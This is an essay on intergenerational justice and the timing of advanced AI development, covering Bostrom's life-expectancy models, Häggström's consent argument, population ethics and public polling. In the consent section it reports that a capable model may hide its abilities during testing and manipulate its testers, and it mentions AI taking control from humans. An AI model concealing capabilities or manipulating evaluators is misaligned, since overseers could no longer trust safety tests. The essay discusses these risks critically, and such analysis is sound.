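# Intergenerational justice and decisions about developing advanced AI

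## The decision and the people it affects

Intergenerational justice is the part of political philosophy concerned with what people alive at one time owe to people alive at another. Its familiar problems are how much to save, how fast to use natural resources and what to do about the climate, and a newer one is advanced AI. Advanced AI means AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level, such as a system that could take over both a law firm's casework and the programming of its own successor. "Superintelligence" means AI far above that level, such as a system that found in a few years treatments for ageing that might take human researchers centuries.

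Very few people decide whether companies and governments build advanced AI systems as fast as possible, delay them, or forgo them. Häggström (2025) pointed out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, written just before OpenAI released GPT-5, that the company's head, Sam Altman, had sought consent from few, if any, of the eight billion people the release might endanger. Nobody could have asked for the consent of people who do not exist yet.

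### What each path may do, and to whom

Three groups have different things at stake. Living adults have already lived part of their lives and, in some countries, can vote. Today's children have more years to lose and cannot vote. Future people are those not yet conceived when the decision is made.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes in a world without superintelligence. He assumes that the average person now alive has 40 years left. He then supposes that medicine directed by superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. No existing treatment comes near this. If the assumption is even roughly right, though, a woman of eighty has much to gain from building fast and little to lose, since she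 will probably not live through a delay of twenty years. A child of eight will probably live through the delay and still be young, so she would be risking some seven decades of life on a launch that might have been safer later. Bostrom accepts that such conflicts exist and that, other things equal, the old, the sick and the poor should want an earlier date than people who are comfortable and secure. Future people gain hardly anything from haste, because they would be born after the transition in any case, and they will never be born if the launch goes badly enough.

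At the death rate Bostrom uses, about 62 million people die in each year that superintelligence is delayed, though it could have saved only some of them. Delay may lower the risk of catastrophe, which would benefit children and future people most, but it may also achieve nothing. A pause is a deliberate delay of any length in training or releasing more capable AI, as when a laboratory holds back a finished model for six months of tests. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, work might move into military programmes or to less scrupulous states, or a moratorium that politicians presented as brief might become a permanent ban.

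If humanity never builds superintelligence, people alive today will age and die on roughly the present schedule, with whatever extra time ordinary medicine adds. Their successors would avoid the dangers of AI but would also lack its help against other dangers, which Bostrom expects to grow as other powerful technologies arrive. A later generation can usually reverse a decision not to build superintelligence, but not a launch that killed everyone.

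If advanced AI is developed, a transition generation will live through its introduction while work and institutions adjust. A translator who loses her trade at fifty belongs to this generation, and so does her son, who is training for an occupation that may not last.

### Four outcomes

The common division of AI outcomes into good and bad is too coarse for questions of justice, because theories of justice differ on which bad outcomes would wrong anyone.

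| Outcome | Living adults | Today's children | Future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction soon | Lose the rest of their lives, which for the very old is a few years | Lose almost a whole life each | Never exist |
| Extinction after the living have died | Lose no years | Lose no years | Some live and die in the catastrophe; the others never exist |
| Lock-in with survivors | Live on under rulers or systems they cannot remove | Spend most of their lives under them | Inherit them and have known nothing else |
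| Success with long and rich lives | May gain centuries, if they live to see it | Will probably live to see it | Start out healthy and wealthy |

The worst of these are usually called existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could become. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) avoid the related term "existential risk" because the line between a catastrophe short of extinction and a mere change for the worse in humanity's course is fuzzy and often causes confusion. There is also a moral reason to distinguish these outcomes. Schmidt and Barrett note that on some views in population ethics, human extinction is neutral or even good apart from its effects on people living today. Someone who holds such a view will regard extinction next year as mass death, but will see little wrong with painless extinction in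 three centuries. Even a philosopher who gives no weight to lives that never begin can still condemn lock-in, because it leaves people in existence who have something to object to.

Lock-in is a state of institutions, values or power that later people cannot practically reverse, such as an all-powerful AI permanently keeping the goals its makers first gave it. It is the extreme form of path dependence, in which earlier choices make some later choices harder. Schmidt and Barrett's example of path dependence is the United States Constitution, which still constrains American decisions after more than two centuries. They also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who has argued that AI surveillance and life extension might let dictators keep power for a very long time. If he is right, the last two rows of the table can describe a single world, because medicine that extends the lives of people now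 living by centuries could also keep them, or the few who rule them, in power for centuries longer.

### Why the unborn are not simply distant contemporaries

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes several features of our relation to future people that make it difficult to extend the ordinary rules of fairness to them, as if they were foreigners distant in time rather than space.

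One difficulty is that future people cannot reciprocate. People alive at the same time can trade and cooperate, or refuse to, but nobody alive in 2300 can do anything in return for someone who was careful in 2026. If justice consists of fair terms between people who can benefit each other, it does not cover the unborn. Several philosophers reply that reciprocity can be indirect, because a generation that received much from its predecessors meets its obligation to them by giving to its successors.

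The living can also leave their remote successors with an inadequate range of options, and those successors can never do anything to the living in return. Among contemporaries, power can shift, and a weak country may become strong. Future people's permanent inability to act against the living matters for whether they have rights. Under the will theory, only someone able to claim or waive a right can hold it, which excludes them. According to the interest theory, a right protects a person's interests whether or not she can enforce it, so future people can have rights. Infants cannot claim or waive rights either, so a defender of the will theory who denies that the unborn have rights still has to explain the standing of infants, perhaps by pointing to guardians who act for them.

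Present generations also determine who will live in the future, and how many. The encyclopedia gives the example of the European Union's Erasmus exchange programme for students. The European Commission estimates that it may have led to more than a million babies since 1987, most of whom would otherwise not exist. A technology that changed where people work and whom they meet all over the world would presumably change who is born on a much larger scale. This raises the non-identity problem, which is that a choice that changes who comes into existence seems to harm none of the people who owe their existence to it. People alive today also cannot know who these future people will be, and can know at most how likely a policy is to affect them in a particular way.

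If advanced AI made 1,400-year lives possible, people alive today would share the world for centuries with people not yet conceived. The two groups could then reciprocate, but on terms the older group had set before the younger one existed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves aside how to resolve conflicts between the claims of present people and those of remote generations, but resolving them is most of the problem in the case of AI.

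### What is best and what the living owe

Much of the writing on AI and the long run gets past these obstacles by adding up value. This is the consequentialist approach, which judges an act only by how much good it produces. Its classic statement in this field is *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), which starts by estimating how many potential lives are lost when humanity delays settling space. The paper takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, to contain about ten trillion stars, and supposes that each could support ten billion people. On those assumptions, each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives. If the people were computer simulations, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

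Bostrom used this argument, which seems to favour haste, to argue for caution. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people could realistically cause lasts years or decades, so delay would lose only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. He concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years, since one per cent of a billion years is ten million. The conclusion applies to anyone who adds up welfare without counting a person for less because many others are also happy, and who does not discount the future steeply.

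The same paper also contains the starting point for the opposite case. On a person-affecting view, an act is valuable for what it does for particular people, and in debates about AI timing these are usually the people who already exist. Someone who holds this view can praise a vaccine for the children it saves but sees no gain in a larger population as such. Bostrom wrote that a person-affecting utilitarian cannot simply put safety first, because it matters to her that the people now alive survive to enjoy the result, so she has to balance their death from old age against their death in a catastrophe. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, his 2026 paper, works out that balance by adding up years of life, but only for people now alive. Bostrom has therefore written both the best-known case for caution and a leading case for speed, and the two differ in whose lives they count. In a note to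 the online version of the 2026 paper, he warns that anyone who wants the best timeline all things considered must also weigh factors he left out.

Bostrom's 2003 argument is a precursor of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of the present or, in the strong version, the key one. Political philosophers paid it little attention. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, found "almost no political philosophy explicitly engaging with longtermist thought", and they kept the remark in the version for the collection *Essays on Longtermism*. They explained that longtermists tend to argue from beneficence, the duty to do good, while political philosophers care more about justice and legitimacy and seldom look very far ahead when they write about future generations. Some recent work connects AI with justice between generations,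 but it can take the technology as given and so help little in deciding whether to build it. For example, *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) is about fair access to AI and the resources it uses up, and *Environmental Slow AI* (2026) is about its environmental costs.

Non-consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends on more than the good it produces. A surgeon acts on a non-consequentialist reason when he withholds a life-saving operation because a competent patient has refused it. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, the philosopher Emma Curran (2025) describes a bystander who sees a driverless train heading for an unconscious man. She can stop it, but doing so will make all the passengers late. With enough passengers, the lateness may add up to more harm than one death, but Curran holds that the bystander must stop the train however many passengers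 there are. Letting it continue for the passengers' sake would be aggregation, which means adding up many people's claims so that together they outweigh one person's stronger claim. The man and each passenger have a complaint, which is an individual's objection to what an option does to them. The man's complaint is against dying, and each passenger's is against arriving late.

When a decision involves risk, the complaints people have against it can depend on whether it is judged ex ante, by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, or ex post, by what people in fact suffer. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran imagines a million people of whom exactly one will die of a disease unless they all take a pill that causes nausea. Ex ante, the pill is worse for every one of them, because the nausea outweighs a one-in-a-million risk of death. But taking it prevents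 a death and causes only nausea, which favors the pill ex post. The two perspectives could conflict in a similar way over launching superintelligence, because a gamble that improves the prospects of each living person may still end with all of them dead.

Other terms concern how to share gains and losses between people or generations. Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so $100 should go to a poor person before a rich one even if both would get equal use from it. Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome, or worst-off position, is best. Someone following it would choose a modest but secure future over a probably splendid one with some chance of destitution. The American philosopher John Rawls's just savings principle sets how much each generation must save so that later ones can have just institutions, as when taxpayers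 fund courts and schools that will outlast them. Buck-passing means taking benefits now and leaving the burdens to later generations, for example by running a reactor without saving money to deal with its waste. Conservation of options is the opposing principle that each generation should pass on at least as wide a range of choices as it received. A generation that gave political control to machines nobody could switch off would violate it.

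### Five positions

Häggström argues that no company may expose everyone to a risk of catastrophe without democratically legitimate agreement from the population at large. Bostrom's case for speed is that people now alive are dying anyway, and that superintelligence, if it comes reasonably soon, offers them longer lives in expectation even at a high risk of disaster. Curran weighs individual complaints by comparing what one person stands to lose with what another does, so tiny improvements in the prospects of vast numbers of future people do not outweigh a single near-certain death. A position with roots in Rawls would judge each path by the generation that fares worst under it, whether that is the transition generation or a much later one. The case for leaving options open goes back to the legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss, who, as *Environmental Slow AI* summarises her, argues that each generation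 holds the planet in trust and owes the next a comparable inheritance.

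## The case that risking everyone's future needs consent

Häggström begins by imagining a man in a taxi with his two closest relatives. The bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether to try jumping the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. In real life, the man would say no. Häggström thinks the head of an AI company should likewise refuse to release a model that might be able, and inclined, to take control of the world from humans.

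Häggström holds that the company has a stronger duty of restraint than the taxi driver. The driver asks the passenger, who knows the odds, and would risk the lives of four people. The company doesn't ask the eight billion people it would put at risk, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the odds for a new model. Häggström grants that a new model could do far more good than a taxi that arrives five minutes early, but he thinks the possible loss has grown by more than the possible gain.

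That last judgement is open to dispute, because much of the taxi case's appeal comes from how little five minutes matters. If one passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital lay across the canal, a 1% risk might be worth taking, and people who stress the daily toll of disease and ageing see AI in roughly that way. Even then, the driver would have to ask the other passengers, because consent is required even when the gamble is a good one.

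Häggström finds a precedent for risking all life on Earth in the first nuclear test, code-named Trinity. Before the test, physicists on the Manhattan Project could not entirely rule out that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Three of them, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, found this very unlikely, but their report ends by calling further work "highly desirable". The project set off the bomb in July 1945, and physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire. The report Häggström cites is dated 1946, after the test, so its last sentence cannot have been a written warning that the project overrode. The precedent still holds, because a few people settled in secret a question on which every life depended, before anyone could be sure of the answer. Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, a model the company released. The report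 found GPT-4 "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources, and added that the risks needed further research.

### How much risk is too much

Nobody can live without endangering others. Häggström points out that anyone who crosses a street has some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. He would not object to an AI release with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation. He hesitates at one in a million, because a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 deaths on average. He gives that figure serious weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, since decision theorists still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He leaves future generations out of the calculation because he has come to think considering them an impractical distraction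 when AI might, by 2030, kill the people now living.

To discuss how much risk is acceptable, Häggström borrows a measure from *Should GPT exist?*, a February 2023 essay by the computer scientist Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI. A person's "Faust parameter" is the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, so far as those questions have answers. Aaronson wrote that his own might be as high as 2%. Häggström treats this number as a general limit, so that an extinction risk below 2% would be no reason to halt AI development. Aaronson's definition was narrower, because it covered a single risk taken in exchange for all the answers at once.

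The difference matters when companies release one model after another. If each release carries an independent 2% risk of destroying humanity, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ. That is 82% after ten releases, 50.3% after 34, 49.3% after 35 and 13% after a hundred. Extinction becomes more likely than survival at the 35th release. Häggström warns that a few dozen releases would be enough to reach that point, counting every company's models together. To keep the total risk over 35 releases at 2%, each could carry a risk of at most about 0.058%, or one in 1,700.

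The sum assumes that each release carries the same, independent risk, so it may be too low or too high. Models are becoming more capable, so later releases may be more dangerous than earlier ones. But if danger grows gradually, people may see it coming and stop. In *AI safety*, a later essay, Aaronson thought that people could presumably recognise a slightly dangerous AI before it was too late, so everything depended on whether a serious threat might appear suddenly between one model and the next. Neither correction justifies judging each release by itself against a limit meant for the whole enterprise.

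Häggström declines to give his own Faust parameter but judges the current risk to be well into double-digit percentages. He also quotes an estimate of 10 to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. He argues that AI companies should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model. Even a proven risk of 2% would not settle whether it is right to impose it on everyone, because a Faust parameter reflects only the risk that one person would accept. Aaronson may risk his own life to learn the true theory of quantum gravity, but his curiosity does not entitle him to risk the life of a farmer in Malawi who would rather see her children grow up.

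### Why nobody can collect eight billion signatures

Medicine deals with this problem through informed consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that a single patient with no medical training can veto some interventions against the will of many expert physicians. This rule works because surgeons can operate on those who agree and leave the others alone, but a company cannot release a dangerous AI only to the people who accept the danger.

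Häggström takes the resulting dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If everyone affected by a large project could veto it, one refusal would stop it, and the technical progress that made modern societies rich would never have happened. Anything less than a veto "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", and Hansson thinks it inappropriate to call that informed consent.

The closest parallel Häggström can find is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming. Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* shows how badly explicit consent fits a technology that affects everyone. No one could ask everyone affected or expect them all to agree. Consent is valid only if people understand what they are accepting, and here even the experts do not. It must also be voluntary, which is hard to claim when refusing changes nothing.

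AI developers have the same trouble with the "informed" part. They test models for dangerous abilities before release, but Häggström argues that they cannot rely on these tests as heavily as they do. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a clever enough model may hide its abilities during testing. A model that excels at manipulation may also manipulate its testers. A developer therefore could not tell even a willing public how large a risk it was accepting.

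Wong uses the term implied consent for consent inferred from people's behaviour, and finds that it needs a common scale for comparing the risks of quite different technologies. It also assumes that the values people act on in a market are the ones they hold as citizens, and that these stay the same over time. The experts who do the inferring end up deciding for everyone else. The inference looks especially weak for AI. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but asking one to draft a letter does not show that a person accepts a risk to everyone's future.

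Häggström therefore falls back on collective democratic consent. He wants elections in which the campaigns centre on AI risk and voters are well informed about it, and he observes that no country has held one. He thinks consent would be needed even if catastrophe were impossible, because advanced AI that worked as intended would still upend the labour market and transform the rest of society. On this view, a developer would have to publish what voters need to know, hold back a dangerous model until a government with a mandate on the question allowed its release, and accept a refusal.

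A democratic vote cannot fully replace individual consent. Wong distinguishes two reasons for wanting consent. It can make a decision legitimate, and it can justify a particular risk to the person who bears it. A fair election can make a release legitimate, but it does not justify the risk to someone who voted against it, and still less to a child who had no vote. The leading companies are American, so a national vote would also exclude most of the people at risk, since Americans are about 4% of the world's population. Häggström wants strict regulation in the United States first and binding international agreements soon after.

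Some writers on geoengineering have similarly retreated from requiring consent. In 2009, Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer called for informed consent to geoengineering research. Wong recounts that by 2013 they had replaced this with decisions by legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, go further and argue that the need for consent to solar geoengineering is not absolute. Wong warns that how much consent people demand depends on the kind of democracy they believe in. Those who want citizens to decide directly will insist on explicit consent, while those content with elected representatives may accept less.

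### Consent on behalf of people who do not exist

Even if a large majority approved the launch of superintelligence in a world referendum, everyone not yet conceived would be left out, and Wong notes that getting their explicit consent is impossible. Philosophers have proposed several substitutes for explicit consent.

Hypothetical consent means what people would agree to under suitable conditions, such as full information and freedom from threats. Decker applies the idea in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog essay in favour of building advanced AI. He believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, but that people who would be born in a world without AI would refuse the same offer, since it puts their existence at risk. However, he thinks asking them makes little sense, because almost any change of course would alter who is born. One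 would have to ask everyone who could ever exist, which in his view is just utilitarianism. He therefore gives up the idea and concludes that the preferences of the living should decide.

His objection counts against consulting particular future individuals, but it is weaker against asking what anyone who had to live under a given outcome could accept. Engineers similarly design stairs without knowing who will use them. This kind of hypothetical consent gives more guidance about lock-in than about extinction, because lock-in leaves people who can object to it.

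Wong raises a deeper doubt about hypothetical consent, since people who would have agreed have not actually agreed. If the authority of hypothetical consent comes from the fairness of the imagined conditions, a developer could appeal to fairness directly and leave out consent. Those conditions must also be acceptable to people with incompatible ideas of a good life. Some people would welcome living for 1,400 years or merging with machines, while others would be horrified. A developer who took this test seriously would have to justify a launch without relying on such ideals and give up features, like permanently fixed values, that the people living with them could reasonably reject.

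Another substitute is a proxy. Schmidt and Barrett note that future people, unlike most groups, cannot press their interests through politics or markets, and they mention institutions meant to represent them. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies and reviews their decisions but cannot veto them. Israel's parliament set up a similar office in 2001 and let it lapse after one term. In September 2024 the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, in which states promised to consider the needs and interests of future people. The declaration is not legally binding and gives no one the power to refuse a risk on their behalf.

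To turn representation into something like consent, a government would have to make AI developers submit their plans to an independent guardian with access to the test results and the power to delay a release. Parents may agree to a dangerous operation on a sick child because the child stands to gain from it, but they may not risk the child's life to lengthen their own. By the same standard, a guardian of future people could accept the risks of AI that would protect them from something worse, but could hardly accept extra risk for an earlier launch, from which they would gain almost nothing. She would therefore nearly always refuse to allow the extra risk, and her veto would give the unborn priority over people who are dying now. There would also be no way to check her work. Children can grow up and reproach their parents, but the people she represents will be born after she is dead, and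 the parliament that appointed her answers only to living voters.

The most demanding substitute for consent is a right not to be exposed to risk. Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, proposes that everyone has a prima facie moral right of this kind, which can be overridden only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. One way to meet this condition is to compensate people for the risk. If someone would want $1,000 to accept a one-in-10,000 chance of death, the proportionate payment for a 2% chance would be $200,000. Paying that to eight billion people would cost $1.6 quadrillion, more than ten times the world's annual economic output. Poorer people might accept less, but many people would want far more than a proportionate sum for a risk as large as 2%.

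The payment would also have to come before the harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, argues that states must provide redress when someone violates the right to life, and that developers who go ahead despite a grave risk they cannot predict should bear more responsibility for it, not less. But the paper concedes that this may not matter if a superintelligent system ends humanity, since liability after a harm can deter only harms that leave someone to sue. A company could not pay future people in advance either. It could leave them a trust fund, but the fund would be worthless after extinction and might be beyond their reach after lock-in.

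Defenders of rapid AI development will answer that its benefits compensate people for the risk. That may be true for an elderly person offered centuries of life, but for people born after the transition to advanced AI, the benefits can justify careful development but not haste.

### Driving to work

If it is wrong to impose a risk of death on people who have not agreed to it, nearly everyone does wrong every day. Decker points out that people may run someone over while driving to work, or pass on the flu by talking to someone. He says that anyone who replies that these risks are small has started arguing about numbers and has "acceded to consequentialism". Aaronson makes a similar point about history, asking who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, electric power and the car.

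Decker's conclusion does not follow. A promise to meet a friend for lunch gives way to a medical emergency but not to a slightly better lunch elsewhere, and we can see that without adding up welfare across people. A right can likewise be stronger against a large risk than a small one. It is harder to say how large a risk must be before the right applies. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* finds that no one has offered a credible way to derive a probability below which a right lapses. It also seems implausible to set such a threshold without considering the benefits. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder argues against those who call the problem insoluble and believes that an ethics based on rights can solve it.

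Hansson's condition explains why driving is usually permissible without appealing to a fixed threshold of risk. Drivers endanger one another, and all of them gain from being able to travel. This reply from reciprocity seems to fail for future people, because they cannot endanger anyone now alive. If driving is acceptable because the risk is mutual, then imposing a risk on future people could never be acceptable. That would rule out AI, but also dams, nuclear waste and most new chemicals, so we would face paralysis again for a different reason.

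However, mutual exposure to risk cannot be the whole explanation. A blind pedestrian who will never drive imposes almost no risk on motorists, yet few people think that traffic wrongs her, provided she benefits from ambulances and deliveries and the rules protect her properly. Her benefit from traffic explains this better than an exchange of risks does. Each generation also inherits risks along with benefits, and passes on both. On this reading, the reply from reciprocity supports a weaker claim, that a risk to future people needs to be part of something that benefits them. Careful development of AI could meet that condition, but a race between companies for market share could not.

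One reply is that a careless driver kills a few people, while a rogue AI might kill everyone. This difference matters less clearly to someone who judges an act by what it does to each individual, because a person who faces a 1% risk of death is in just as much danger whether she would die alone or with the rest of humanity. Calling the second case worse because more people die means adding up harms across people, which many opponents of consequentialism try to avoid. They can argue instead that a disaster on that scale also destroys everything that makes ordinary risks tolerable, including hospitals, courts, insurers and relatives who would take in an orphan.

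The remaining argument is irreversibility. The less say future people have in present decisions, the more important it is that they can undo the mistakes. Societies that allowed cars later added seat belts and speed limits, and any generation could have banned cars altogether, but extinction or lock-in would allow no such correction.

But caution can also have irreversible effects. Aaronson gives the example of campaigners against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, who believed they were protecting the future. In his view, they drove the world to burn more fossil fuel and left their descendants a hotter planet. Those descendants had not agreed to this, and a permanent ban on advanced AI would also bind people who had not agreed to it. An argument from consent therefore cannot assume that inaction needs no permission. It does favour a pause over a hurried launch or a permanent ban, because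 later people can end a pause.

### What the living say

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against the dangers of AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". More than 700 people backed it at the launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* put the count at almost 65,000 within weeks, and a list the institute kept in 2026 showed 134,015. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Although the signatories are varied, they are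 not a representative sample of the public because they chose to sign.

The Future of Life Institute commissioned the firm Bryson Gillette to poll 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 to show what the public wanted. The margin of error was 2.2 points. According to the institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks and can improve themselves. The description added that proponents expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. When asked how such AI should be developed, 64% said either never or only once it was proven safe and controllable, including 30% of all respondents who chose never. In a separate question, 64% favoured an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. Only 5% wanted development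 as quickly as possible, according to the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

The institute's president, Max Tegmark, used that last figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", as quoted by Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. But the 95% includes 16% whom the pollsters classed as ambiguous and about 11% who were content to leave development to normal business processes. Some answers were also inconsistent. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and an even larger share supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have endorsed both.

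The poll also bears on Decker's belief that everyone alive would gamble on immortality. While 58% of respondents called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, 66% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to. Nobody asked respondents whether they would accept a stated risk of death for a stated chance of a longer life, so the poll does not refute him, but it suggests that developers should not take the public's agreement for granted.

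Polls from less committed sponsors show more ambivalence. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults from 7 to 16 October 2025 and found that respondents saw both risks and benefits in AI. *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* (The Brighter Side of News, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,330 adult citizens, conducted for the Annenberg Public Policy Center from 17 February to 20 March, in which 49% opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. These questions concern today's technology and its local effects, so the answers are little evidence of whether people would accept a risk of extinction.

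The nearest thing to informed consent comes from a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults, conducted from 30 July to 7 August 2025. Before answering, respondents read a briefing and the strongest arguments on each side, which experts from both camps had checked. 74% favoured working towards a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, down from 81% in 2024. The questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), reports a response rate of 7.9% from opt-in panels, so the sample may be unrepresentative even after weighting. The method would work well for questions about superintelligence, because it shows what people think after hearing the case against their first reaction.

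These surveys covered only people in the United States, and the Statement on Superintelligence does not specify whose buy-in it requires or how strong that buy-in must be. If every living adult agreed to a dangerous launch, that would satisfy the Statement's demand for public support, and only its demand for scientific consensus on safety would protect future people.

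## The case for speed on behalf of people alive today

The informed elections that Häggström wants would take years to organise, and about 170,000 people would die each day in the meantime. Opponents of rapid AI development often compare it to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing, but Bostrom compares it to heart surgery. Without an operation, a patient with advanced coronary disease may have several months to live. A bypass could kill him, but if it succeeds he gains years of better health. He might sensibly wait for a more skilful surgeon, though not for long, because the disease could kill him first.

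The comparison between launching advanced AI and undergoing risky surgery fits an eighty-year-old with heart failure better than it fits humanity. The patient risks only his own life, whereas a launch would risk the lives of eight billion people at once, most of whom are not ill. But the comparison holds in that people who refuse the operation also die, though later.

Besides future people, Bostrom leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as digital minds and theology. Ignoring future people determines much of the answer, and the person-affecting view behind that choice is contested. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024) argues against every possible version of it. Other supporters of speed argue directly against the longtermist case for delay. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* objects that Bostrom's 2003 argument assumed a danger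 that would permanently end all intelligent life on Earth, which best describes something like a giant asteroid. An AI that replaced humanity would itself be intelligent, so the argument may not apply to it, though replacement would still be bad for the people replaced.

### A duty to people who will otherwise die

Adding up years of life is a consequentialist method, even when it covers only the living. It becomes part of a theory of justice when it serves a duty, most obviously the duty to aid someone who will otherwise die. A 78-year-old man with a failing heart may live if superintelligence arrives in 2032 but will almost certainly be dead if it arrives in 2050. His claim to aid avoids the non-identity problem because he exists whatever anyone decides about AI and is better off under one choice than under the other.

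The duty to aid has limits. A doctor may not give an untested drug to a whole town because some residents are dying, since the drug could kill the others. Most people think the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to rescue. A defender of speed therefore has to show that a launch would also be good for the people it endangers, including those who are well. Bostrom's figures can support this claim, because if nearly everyone alive has better prospects with an early launch, the launch offers each of them a rescue and does not sacrifice some for others.

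### How much risk a longer life is worth

The simplest version of the calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Let *x* be the probability that a launch kills everyone at once. With Bostrom's figures of 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, a launch raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

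The limit is so high because success would give people so many more years of life. If it gave them 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Both limits would rise if life after the launch were also better. With years twice as good as present ones, Bostrom puts the limit at 98.6% for 1,400 years and 66.7% for 60.

An average can hide differences in people's interests. Only the middle row of the table below comes from the paper. The other rows apply the same formula to an 80-year-old woman with about nine years left to live and an 8-year-old child with about seventy.

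| Person | Highest risk worth taking if success brings 1,400 years | Highest risk worth taking if success adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Woman of 80 | 99.4% | 69% |
| Average person | 97.1% | 33% |
| Child of 8 | 95% | 22% |

If medicine could offer 1,400 years of life, the old and the young would agree about almost any risk. If it could offer only twenty more years, a launch with a 40% risk would be a good bet for the woman and a terrible one for the child. The claim that speed is in everyone's interest therefore depends on medicine extending life far more than it ever has.

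The calculation also treats death as the worst outcome. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human interests, might not kill everyone, and that the tolerable probability of misalignment could therefore be higher still, plausibly as high as 100%. But some survivors might be worse off than if they had died, for example if a dictator used the same medicine to keep his prisoners alive. If failure meant 1,400 years as bad as the years after success would be good, the condition would become (1 − 2*x*) × 1,400 > 40, and the ceiling would fall from 97% to about 49%.

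Similar models have produced much lower limits on acceptable risk when they included more than the decision-makers' own survival. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He added that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger gambles, so spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk. A technique that made a launch somewhat safer could persuade these actors to launch sooner.

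### How long to wait

Even a risk well below the ceiling may be worth reducing first. If a year of research would halve the danger, launching today would be foolish. Bostrom therefore asks how long to wait while safety improves. He assumes that people die at a constant yearly rate *m₀* = 1/40 before the launch and *m₁* = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p₀* and shrinks continuously at rate *r*. Life expectancy is highest with a wait of

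*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p₀*(*m₀* + *r*)/(*m₀* − *m₁*)] years,

or with an immediate launch if the formula gives zero or less.

Bostrom finds that the best wait is 8.1 months if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. A simple check, which is not in the paper, is consistent with this result. If the launch happens now, a person alive today has a 0.80 chance of reaching the good outcome. If it happens in a year, the risk will be 18%, but one person in 40 will have died, so the chance is 0.975 × 0.82, or just under 0.80. Waiting a year therefore makes almost no difference to that person's chance.

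But a one in 40 chance of dying is far too high for the first year. It would mean about 205 million deaths, while about 62 million people actually die each year, or roughly 0.76% of 8.2 billion. At that rate, the chance of reaching the good outcome after waiting a year is 0.9924 × 0.82, or about 0.81, so waiting is better. On average, about 113 million more of the people now alive would reach it.

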